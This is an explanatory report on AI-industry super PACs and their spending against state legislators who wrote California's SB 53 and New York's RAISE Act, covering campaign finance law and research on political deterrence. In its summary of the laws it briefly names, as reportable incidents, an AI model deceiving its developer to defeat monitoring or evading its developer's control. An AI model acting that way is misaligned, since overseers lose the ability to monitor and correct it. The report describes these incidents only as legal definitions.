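# AI industry super PACs and the state legislators who write frontier AI safety laws

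## State AI safety laws and the campaign money allowed against their authors

Since August 2025, investors and executives in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry have paid for campaigns against American politicians who want to regulate it. Their first named target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and then ran for Congress. The network that attacked him, Leading the Future, works through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Donors who favour regulation built a rival network, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up separate committees for state races. The United States has no federal statute on catastrophic risk from AI, so the binding rules have come from state legislatures. If campaign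 money deters state lawmakers from writing such rules, they may not get passed anywhere else in the country.

### What the two laws require

A frontier AI safety bill requires developers of the most capable AI models, which lawmakers call frontier models, to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or undergo audits. Two such bills became law in late 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September. His office presented it as the first law of its kind in the country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December after the legislature agreed to a rewrite. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency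 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final text, which is close to California's, on 27 March 2026.

Both laws use the same two thresholds. They appear in the enacted California text, which a public archive of AI legislation reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and in the final New York text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Under both laws a large frontier developer must:

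- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of the part that outside evaluators played
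- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

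The laws' definitions limit them to extreme cases. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The list of reportable incidents is similarly narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can be reportable before any harm occurs only if a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring or controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and does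 so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Neither law sets a safety standard or requires an independent audit. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state may penalise it for not following that framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction. California's law also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities.

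The California and New York laws differ mainly in their deadlines, filing rules and the powers they give the regulator. The law firm Alston & Bird reports when California's law took effect, and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares the remaining provisions.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
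| Receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Company registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, including major owners; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
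| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Regulator's power to add duties | Narrow: may accept equivalent federal incident rules | Broad: may add reporting and publication requirements |

The last row may be the most important. New York's regulator can extend the law without another legislative vote, so an extension need not expose legislators to another round of campaign spending by its opponents.

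The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Both legislatures also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told CIO Dive (2025) that he found the industry's resistance "a bit surprising" because the proposed requirements were not stringent. He thought the companies expected much larger demands later and were preparing for those. This is one observer's reading, but it would explain heavy spending against laws that cost a large developer little to obey.

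SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, carried in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut their models down, and would have made them liable for harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and prominent AI researchers among the bill's supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress among its opponents. The bill passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that a California-only approach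 might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". CIO Dive reported that a 2025 proposal to block state AI laws for ten years failed for lack of votes, but Congress passed no safety law of its own, and shortly before the June 2026 primaries Newsday (2026) still described the industry as essentially unregulated at the federal level. SB 53 replaced the liability and shutdown provisions with publication and reporting requirements, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

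### Super PACs, independent spending and political nonprofits

American election law treats money given to a candidate differently from money spent on messages about a candidate, and it strictly limits gifts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), corporations and unions may not give to federal candidates from their own funds. They may set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects limited donations and may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

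There is no limit on independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, defines an independent expenditure in *Understanding independent expenditures* as spending on a communication that expressly calls for the election or defeat of an identified candidate and is made without coordination with any candidate, campaign or party. Coordination includes acting at a campaign's request or suggestion. If a group coordinates an advertisement with a campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution, which is subject to the ordinary limits and is illegal if a corporation paid for the advertisement.

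Three court decisions produced the present system. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not permit limits on independent expenditures. The Court reasoned that spending not coordinated with a candidate is less valuable to that candidate and less likely to be exchanged for political favors. In January 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations and unions to pay for such spending directly. Later that year, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that if independent spending does not corrupt, the government has no anticorruption reason to cap donations to a group that makes only independent expenditures. Such groups became known as super PACs. They may take unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees. According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, they may not take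 money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations.

The reasoning in these cases is about donors who help a candidate and might later receive favours in return. It applies poorly to spending meant to punish a legislator for a bill. A super PAC can attack one candidate without contacting any other, so the ban on coordination hardly restricts such attacks. It does not even need to prefer another candidate. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground for the AI Industry* reports that Leading the Future endorsed none of Bores's opponents, possibly because his main rivals did not share its views on regulation either.

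The Supreme Court loosened the rules further on 30 June 2026, when it struck down limits on the money that political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (CBS News, *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits*, 2026). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) stresses that the ruling left the coordination ban on super PACs and other outside groups in place.

In November 2024, Maine voters approved a measure that bars anyone from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures in state and local races, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. Two Maine PACs sued. The Campaign Legal Center, which joined the defence, argues in *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al* that super PACs give wealthy interests a way to corrupt politicians. The Supreme Court has never reviewed *SpeechNow*, as the Bangor Daily News (2025)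 pointed out, although other lower courts have followed it. If the courts let it stand, a cap like Maine's would matter a good deal for state legislators because it would limit contributions to the committees that spend on their races.

Political nonprofits, called 501(c)(4)s after the section of the tax code that covers them, are the other main channel. They may run issue ads, such as ads urging voters to oppose a bill, and may do some election work. They generally do not have to disclose their donors. Super PACs do, but when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing may name the nonprofit but not its donors.

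### Races for Congress and races for the statehouse

The AI industry has spent money on two kinds of election involving state legislators. The kind of election affects what the money can achieve and how much of it the public can see.

Bores was a state legislator running for Congress, so his seat in the state legislature was not at stake in that race, and the RAISE Act was already law. Defeating him could keep an advocate of regulation out of Congress, but it could affect New York's legislature only if his former colleagues concluded that such bills end careers. In an opinion piece quoted by Gizmodo, Bores warned that his defeat would send a "chilling effect" into every statehouse. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and it would take evidence from other legislators to show whether they drew that lesson.

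Campaign money has a more direct effect when a legislator runs for a state seat, because the winner will vote on the next state bill. Meta targeted these elections through the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC that backs state candidates of both parties who support the technology industry. State races also usually cost less, so a sum that would make little difference in a congressional campaign can dominate the advertising in a legislative district.

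Most of the money spent on elections involving legislators who wrote AI bills went to races for Congress. Gizmodo reported that outside groups had spent more than $40 million in Bores's Manhattan district by the morning of the primary. That total includes spending on other candidates and by groups with no interest in AI, but committees on both sides of the AI dispute supplied a large part of it.

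Federal and state races also have different disclosure systems. In a federal race, a committee must report to the FEC within 48 hours each time its independent expenditures reach $10,000. During the last 20 days before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Committees total their spending separately for each election and office, as the FEC's *Independent expenditures* explains, so anyone can track spending in a particular House primary almost as it happens.

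Committees report spending on state candidates to state agencies under state law. Each state has its own forms, thresholds and deadlines, and a committee active in several states may have records in several places. The FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs* notes that some federal committees may also spend on nonfederal elections if the amounts and sources comply with state law, which makes it harder to tell from one filing what a group has done. National trackers that rely on FEC data therefore capture congressional races well but miss much of the spending on state seats. Congressional races probably did draw more money than state races, given the sums spent in Manhattan, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and a low national figure for state races is weak evidence that little money went to them.

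### What makes a state a viable venue

A state is a viable place for frontier AI safety law if a bill can get sponsors, pass in meaningful form and stay in force. A state may meet some of these conditions and not others, and campaign money does not affect all three in the same way.

Sponsorship is the condition most exposed to a spending threat and the hardest to observe, because a legislator who decides against writing a bill leaves no voting record and usually no document. The number of bills introduced gives some indication, but Meta's count of more than 1,100 AI-related state bills in 2025 includes many that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

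A bill passes in meaningful form if the signed law still places at least one enforceable duty on the largest developers: to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents or undergo an audit. SB 1047 found a sponsor and passed both houses, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 meets the standard, although it requires less than SB 1047 did. The standard is deliberately modest because a stricter one would count nearly every legislative compromise as a failure. A weakened bill is evidence of industry influence only if something connects the change to the industry, and campaign spending is one of several possible causes. The SB 1047 veto, for example, came almost a year before Leading the Future existed.

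After a state AI safety law passes, a later legislature can repeal it, a court can strike it down, or Congress can override it through federal preemption. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the industry fails to stop a bill in California or New York, it can therefore still seek to have Congress override the law. Money spent on congressional races may serve that purpose even if it never changes a state legislator's vote.

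## How a spending threat can change a legislator's vote

An outside group can change what a legislature does by replacing a legislator who opposes it, gaining access to the people who win, or deterring legislators it never attacks. It may attempt all three with the same money, but each leaves different evidence. A group can lose an election and still deter other lawmakers, or win many elections without changing any votes.

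### Replacement, access and deterrence

Replacement works by changing who wins an election. A committee picks a candidate whose position it dislikes and pays for advertising against that person or for an opponent. The attempt fails if the ads move too few votes to change the result, or if the winner votes the same way on the policy as the defeated candidate would have. This is expensive because the committee has to pay for each seat separately and one seat rarely decides a bill.

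A committee that wants access backs someone who will probably win anyway. The candidate can see who paid for the ads, even if the committee and the campaign never coordinated. After the election, the industry's lobbyists ask for meetings, and the new member has a reason to grant them. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, who studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably at least listen to an industry that spends heavily and may be afraid of angering it. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the same outlet a simpler explanation, that the AI committees' strategy is "to elect kindred spirits" who already agree with them.

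The case of Chris Gober, a Republican who won a congressional primary in Texas, fits both accounts. American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, and his campaign website listed American dominance in AI among his priorities. If he votes with the industry in Congress, that vote alone will not show that the money influenced him.

A super PAC can deter lawmakers by attacking one of them, or announcing that it will, and making clear which bill provoked it. Other lawmakers then reassess the political risk of a similar bill. Some decline to sponsor one, while others weaken a bill's text or let it die in committee without a vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, who believes the super PACs' strategies are partly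 "about sending a signal to other politicians". He reads Leading the Future's signal as a warning that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Public First, the rival network, signals that lawmakers who lead such a push can count on its support.

### Fairshake and the 2024 elections

The AI industry's committees took their method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and their executives. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) gives a higher figure, $200 million, but doesn't break it down. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, also does communications work for Fairshake.

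Fairshake launched its first large attack in February 2024, against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman who had voted against bills the crypto industry wanted and was running for an open Senate seat. The group spent about $10 million on ads that called her a fake, an actor and a hypocrite, according to The Columbian's *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary*. In a statement reproduced in CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024), Fairshake accused her of taking money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies, contrary to her claims. The writer Molly White found that one ad was based on three donations of $500, $2,000 and $2,900 from individual executives.

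Porter finished a distant third. Fairshake then boasted that her alliance with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of crypto, had "ended her career in Congress". Porter lost by so much that she might have lost without the ads, so the race is weak evidence that the $10 million decided it. The boast may have deterred other politicians more than the ads did, because they could learn from it why Fairshake had attacked her.

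The largest sum went to the Ohio Senate race. Senator Sherrod Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had voted against a bill to loosen crypto rules, and had criticized the industry in committee for the "fraud, the scams, and the outright theft". Defend American Jobs, a super PAC funded by Fairshake, spent $40.1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Nearly all of that money paid for ads bought between 13 August and 12 September, according to Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that Moreno, who won the election, had promised through his spokeswoman to be a staunch ally of the industry.

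Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given to Fairshake, objected when it backed a Republican in a race that could decide control of the Senate. In an email to industry executives, he called the decision short-sighted and stupid and said he would stop donating, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024). CNBC nevertheless lists him among the donors to Leading the Future, which also backs candidates of both parties.

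Fairshake's preferred candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. That figure probably overstates its power, because a committee can raise its success rate by choosing likely winners, and other groups worked for some of the same results. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* identifies races in which both Fairshake and the pro-Israel group AIPAC spent more than $1 million. AIPAC did not spend against Brown, so Ohio is the stronger example of crypto money's influence.

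Congress then became more supportive of the crypto industry. A major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, became law. A broader bill on digital assets, which large crypto companies favoured, made significant progress. CNBC attributes both to Fairshake's spending, but the same election gave Republicans control of the Senate, which could explain much of the shift.

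The threat of spending may have changed how Brown talks about cryptocurrency. He is running for the Senate again in 2026, and Ackley's *Crypto Super PAC Draws Notice, Fear With Huge Campaign War Chest* describes him as measured on the subject. His campaign said that he "recognizes that cryptocurrency is a part of America's economy" and would keep an open mind. He may have changed his view or adapted to Ohio's voters, but a candidate who feared a second $40 million campaign would probably speak much the same way. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties are "scared they're going to replicate that model".

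### Why the ads do not mention AI

Fairshake's ads almost never mentioned crypto, BNN Bloomberg reported. Its ads for Moreno praised his family and his views on energy. The industry wanted to change crypto policy, but few voters choose a senator based on that issue, and an ad about crypto might have reminded voters of the industry's scandals. Fairshake therefore ran whatever ads seemed most likely to help its candidate or hurt the opponent.

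AI presents the same difficulty, because an ad that attacked a candidate for regulating AI would leave many voters indifferent and might persuade others to support that candidate. Rogelberg reports that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 political issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and the Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of American adults worried that government would not regulate it enough.

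Leading the Future campaigns on immigration, living costs and party loyalty. In Texas it called Gober a "MAGA warrior". In Manhattan its Democratic arm, Think Big, attacked Alex Bores over his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration enforcement agency. The Texas Tribune found that most ads from AI committees in the state's congressional races, including committees that favour regulation, did not explicitly mention AI.

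Voters thus see an ad about immigration, while politicians, who follow political news closely, learn who paid for it and which bill provoked it. A candidate's defeat after such ads is therefore weak evidence of what the district thinks of AI regulation. The committee also takes a risk, because the publicity that warns politicians can reach voters too. Bores told the Los Angeles Times that the industry's openness about its motive had been "nothing but a benefit so far", though as a candidate in the middle of a campaign he had good reason to say so.

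### When a legislator drops a bill

A legislator who wants to stay in office will drop a bill when:

**chance of being targeted × fall in the chance of winning × value of the seat > benefit of sponsoring the bill**

The chance of being targeted means the extra chance that comes from sponsoring the bill. The value of the seat includes any higher office it might lead to. The benefit of sponsoring includes everything the legislator would gain from the bill, such as the satisfaction of acting on conviction, press coverage and new donors. The legislator has to guess all four quantities, and a single well-publicised defeat can change those guesses without changing the real odds.

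The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The value of the seat is 100, and the benefit of sponsoring is 3.

| Legislator's situation | Chance of being targeted | Fall in chance of winning | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seat, little-known bill | 5% | 2 points | 0.1 | Sponsors |
| Difficult primary, prominent bill | 50% | 10 points | 5 | Drops the bill |
| The same, after a colleague's defeat | 60% | 20 points | 12 | Drops the bill |
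| Difficult primary, but the attack backfires | 50% | −4 points | −2 (a gain) | Sponsors |

The terms multiply, so a threat has no force if any of them is zero. A legislator who plans to retire has no seat to lose, and one with no serious opponent has little reason to worry about ads. Instead of dropping a bill, a legislator can also weaken it until the super PAC loses interest. CNBC reports that Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive version. If other lawmakers conclude that a bill's strength determines whether its author becomes a target, the threat may lead them to write weaker bills rather than fewer.

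The last row shows backlash, the attention, money or votes that a candidate gains because an unpopular group attacks them. When that gain outweighs the damage from the ads, the middle term turns negative, and a higher chance of being targeted makes the bill more attractive to sponsor. For this to happen, voters have to learn who is paying for the ads, dislike that group, and care enough to act on it. A candidate for Congress in Manhattan can expect reporters to spread the news, but a state legislator in a district with little local press may have to pay to spread it. Backlash is therefore probably harder to produce in the races where attacks cost least. A rival committee can also reduce the damage from an attack by spending money to defend the bill's author.

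The first term depends partly on the committee's budget. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. At that price, a fund of $54 million would pay for about seven targets, and the full $125 million the network had raised by the end of 2025 would pay for about fifteen. If seventy legislators sponsored strong bills at the same time, seven attacks would give each a one-in-ten chance of being targeted. But few legislators lead on frontier AI bills, so even seven attacks could target most of the lead authors in the country.

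State races cost much less than congressional ones. Meta announced $65 million for committees active in state races, with $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California group. If a statehouse race costs about $190,000, $65 million would pay for about 340 races, slightly more than the 333 seats in the California and New York legislatures combined. Many campaigns in those two states cost far more than that, so Meta could not contest every seat. But a threat confined to prominent bill authors in congressional races could still extend to ordinary members in state ones.

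### Threats that leave no trace in spending records

A committee can use the same dollar to threaten many people until it spends that dollar. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models elections on this basis. Earlier models treated a donation as a bargain between a group and the candidate who receives it. In this model, the group's offer to each candidate also depends on what the opponent does. Suppose the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she withholds her support. She will concede as much as she would for a $12,000 donation in the earlier models, but the public record will show only $2,000.

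The model addresses an old puzzle about why interest groups spend so little on policies that are worth so much to them. The American sugar industry gained over $1 billion from federal support in 1998 and contributed $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. Its 17 political action committees also held $800,000 in reserve. Chamon and Kaplan calculated that 11 of them could each have threatened every House winner with giving $10,000, the legal maximum, to an opponent. Those threats add up to $48 million, 40 times what the committees gave in House races.

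They checked the model against contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. Groups that divided their money fairly evenly between the parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the closest contests, only 7.4 per cent of their money was two-sided in this way, although standard models predict that nearly all of it should be. Candidates who won easily received about $182,000 on average from these groups, in 2010 dollars, compared with about $133,000 for candidates in close races. Partisan groups gave more to candidates in close races than to those who won easily.

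These patterns fit the theory, but a group that only wanted access would also give to safe winners. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. Their main example of retaliation is the tobacco industry. After Democrats supported laws and lawsuits against the industry, its committees cut the Democratic share of their donations from 49 per cent in 1990 to 21 per cent by 1998.

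Their data also predate super PACs. In the model, limits on contributions weaken threats, so threats should be stronger when independent spending is unlimited, as it is for the AI industry's super PACs. The model also assumes that the group will do what it threatens. A real committee has to convince people that it will. That may be one reason to spend $8 million on a congressional primary that could not repeal the RAISE Act, since the spending would make the next threat easier to believe.

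### How many votes the advertising moves

A rational legislator should fear an attack only as far as it can cost votes, and research suggests that the number of votes it can cost depends heavily on the type of election. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). Most of the experiments compared voters who received mail, phone calls or visits from a campaign with similar voters who did not. Their best estimate was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, which is effectively none. Earlier contact sometimes persuaded voters at first, but the effect faded before election day.

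Kalla and Broockman argue that campaign leaflets have little influence on voters who already know which candidate is the Democrat. In primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates, the average effect was 4.5 percentage points. But the few available studies vary so widely that the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4, so the primary result is only promising evidence of persuasion. Kalla and Broockman also had little evidence on television advertising, where super PACs spend much of their money.

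Lynn Vavreck, John Sides and a third political scientist studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018, in work described in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* To separate the effect of ads from the rest of the campaign, they compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where viewers saw different numbers of ads. An advantage of 100 airings added about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in a presidential race, 0.08 or 0.09 in a House race, and about 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so new information is more likely to change their minds. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects fade quickly, but that "small does not mean inconsequential, especially in a close race".

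The study covered general elections but no state legislative races. If its pattern extends further down the ballot, ads should have the largest effect in those races, and Kalla and Broockman's results suggest this would be especially true in primaries. A legislator whose party always wins the district may face a serious risk of losing the primary, despite having little to worry about in November.

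### State policy after *Citizens United*

The 2010 *Citizens United* ruling let researchers look for the combined effect of all three mechanisms. It ended bans on independent spending by corporations in 23 states, which researchers could compare with the states that already allowed such spending.

*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compared each affected state with a weighted average of unaffected states that had followed a similar path before 2010, and measured how far the two diverged up to 2016. Corporate income tax rates in the affected states fell by about 4 per cent relative to the comparison, and by about 8 per cent in the eight states that had banned corporate but not union spending. Rules on civil lawsuits also shifted in companies' favour. Laws on abortion, gun control and the compulsory purchase of property showed no significant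 change, which suggests that the ruling did more than make these states generally more conservative.

Independent spending by companies and unions equalled only about a fifth of the money that state candidates raised. Gilens and colleagues argue that the amount spent may matter less than a company's ability to spend more when its interests are threatened. This is close to Chamon and Kaplan's theory, but the study measured policy, not legislators' fears. Part of the effect may have come from new legislators taking seats rather than sitting legislators changing their votes, since three earlier studies they cite found that the ruling helped Republicans win state legislative seats.

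Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson dispute the tax result in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2022). They compared tax rates, tax rules, revenues and special tax breaks for individual firms in 21 affected states and 27 others, before and after the ruling, and found no significant effect on any of these. They also argue that the earlier study's matching method leaves too much to the researchers' judgement.

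For most tax rates, their null result rules out only changes larger than 10 to 20 per cent, so they could have missed a fall of 4 per cent. They also caution that corporate money might affect other kinds of regulation, and that the old bans may never have restrained corporate influence. Together, the two studies make a large effect on state taxes unlikely but leave a small one possible. Neither study looked at an industry that singles out legislators who write one type of bill, which is a narrower and more personal threat than a general rise in corporate spending.

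*The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) reviews other channels of influence that campaign records partly or entirely miss, including charitable giving, undisclosed political money, personal connections and the mobilisation of employees. A company that threatens a legislator's re-election may also be lobbying the governor and funding a local charity, so the super PAC's threat is not the only possible explanation for a changed vote.

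### What each mechanism predicts

If the committees change policy by replacing legislators, their targets should lose races that were in doubt before the vote more often than similar candidates whom nobody attacked, and the winners should take a different position on AI. A target's defeat is weak evidence of this if the target was already far behind or the winner supports the same rules.

If a committee spends money to gain access, it should support probable winners, including candidates in safe seats. Its candidates would then have a high success rate, but that would be almost no evidence of persuasion. Evidence for the access account would have to come after the election, from members who meet the industry more often or drop positions they held before the committee supported them. Members who agreed with the industry all along would fit Roberts's account better.

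If spending threats deter legislators, the effect should be visible among those whom no super PAC has attacked. After a prominent attack, fewer of them should sponsor frontier AI safety bills, or the bills they introduce should be weaker. The change should be greatest among those who face difficult primaries in states where the super PACs are active, and it should be larger if the target loses. If backlash is stronger than the threat, legislators attacked over their bills will publicize the attacks, use them to raise money, and win, and more of their colleagues will sponsor such bills.

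## The rival committees, their donors and their aims

How seriously legislators take a spending threat depends partly on how much money the group has and whether its donors will keep giving. Leading the Future announced the largest budget in 2025. By the November 2026 election, Public First claimed to have spent more, and two of Leading the Future's best-known donors had stopped giving. Meta ran a separate operation for state races.

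### Leading the Future and its affiliates

Leading the Future launched in late August 2025. The network promised to support candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not, in both primaries and general elections, according to its launch statement in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York and California enacted frontier AI safety laws within four months of the launch.

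Two political strategists from opposite parties run the network. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and once worked as a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign, according to Fortune (2025). Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, and he also works for the crypto super PAC Fairshake.

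The statement named five supporters:

- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z
- Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna
- Joe Lonsdale of the venture capital firm 8VC
- Ron Conway of the investment firm SV Angel
- Perplexity, an AI start-up.

Most of the money in federal filings enters through a super PAC that is also called Leading the Future. That super PAC then sends money to American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Each received $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and another $10 million in the second, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Another $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. Adding up the receipts of all these committees counts the transferred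 money twice.

The network also includes a political nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue ads. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it appeared ready to target politicians who wanted to regulate AI at the state level. In November 2025 the network began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2025) republished.

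David Sacks, a White House adviser, backs Innovation Council Action, another pro-industry nonprofit. The group planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose.

### What Leading the Future pledged, raised and spent

News reports give very different figures for the size of this network, largely because they mix pledges, receipts and spending. The network's announcements also cover all its affiliates, while the main super PAC's federal filings cover only that committee.

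| Amount | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | Commitments that the network announced | August 2025 |
| $50.1 million | Receipts of the main super PAC, from federal filings | August to December 2025 |
| More than $125 million | Total that the network said it had raised | February 2026 |
| More than $140 million | Total that the network announced for itself and its affiliates | April 2026 |
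| $75.8 million | All receipts of the main super PAC, from federal filings | Up to 30 June 2026 |
| At least $54 million | The network's spending on the midterm elections | Up to November 2026 |

The $100 million comes from the network's launch statement, and the $50.1 million and $125 million come from Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. The receipts up to June come from Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026), and the spending total comes from NDTV Profit. The $140 million is ambiguous because Axios reported that the network had raised it, while NDTV Profit described it as committed.

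The $140 million exceeds the main super PAC's receipts by about $64 million. Some of the difference may have gone straight to the affiliates, including the nonprofit, whose donors are not public. Some may have been pledged but never paid. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, but they gave $25 million. If the network counted the whole pledge in its announcements, the unpaid half would account for $25 million of the gap.

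The filings also suggest that the main super PAC depended on very few people. Andreessen Horowitz's co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, although other outlets credit some or all of that money to the firm. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Together these gifts total $75 million, leaving less than $1 million from everyone else up to the end of June. Support from Lonsdale, Conway and Perplexity showed that the industry's backing was wider, but they cannot have given this committee much.

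The super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It raised only about $700,000 in the second quarter, calculated by subtracting the first-quarter and 2025 receipts from the June total. It still had $31.5 million at the end of June, so it had no immediate need for more.

### Meta's committees for state races

Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, run it. According to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, the company gave it three aims: to defend American technology companies, to advocate progress in AI, and to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Because the third aim covers social media as well as AI, a Meta-funded campaign against a state legislator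 may have nothing to do with a frontier AI safety bill.

Meta had launched a separate committee for California the month before. It put $45 million into the national project and $20 million into the California one. It later added Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Axios, citing The New York Times, reported that Meta was putting $65 million into the two new committees. That is also the sum of the two earlier commitments, so the figure may cover all four committees. If the $65 million was new money, Meta committed $130 million in total.

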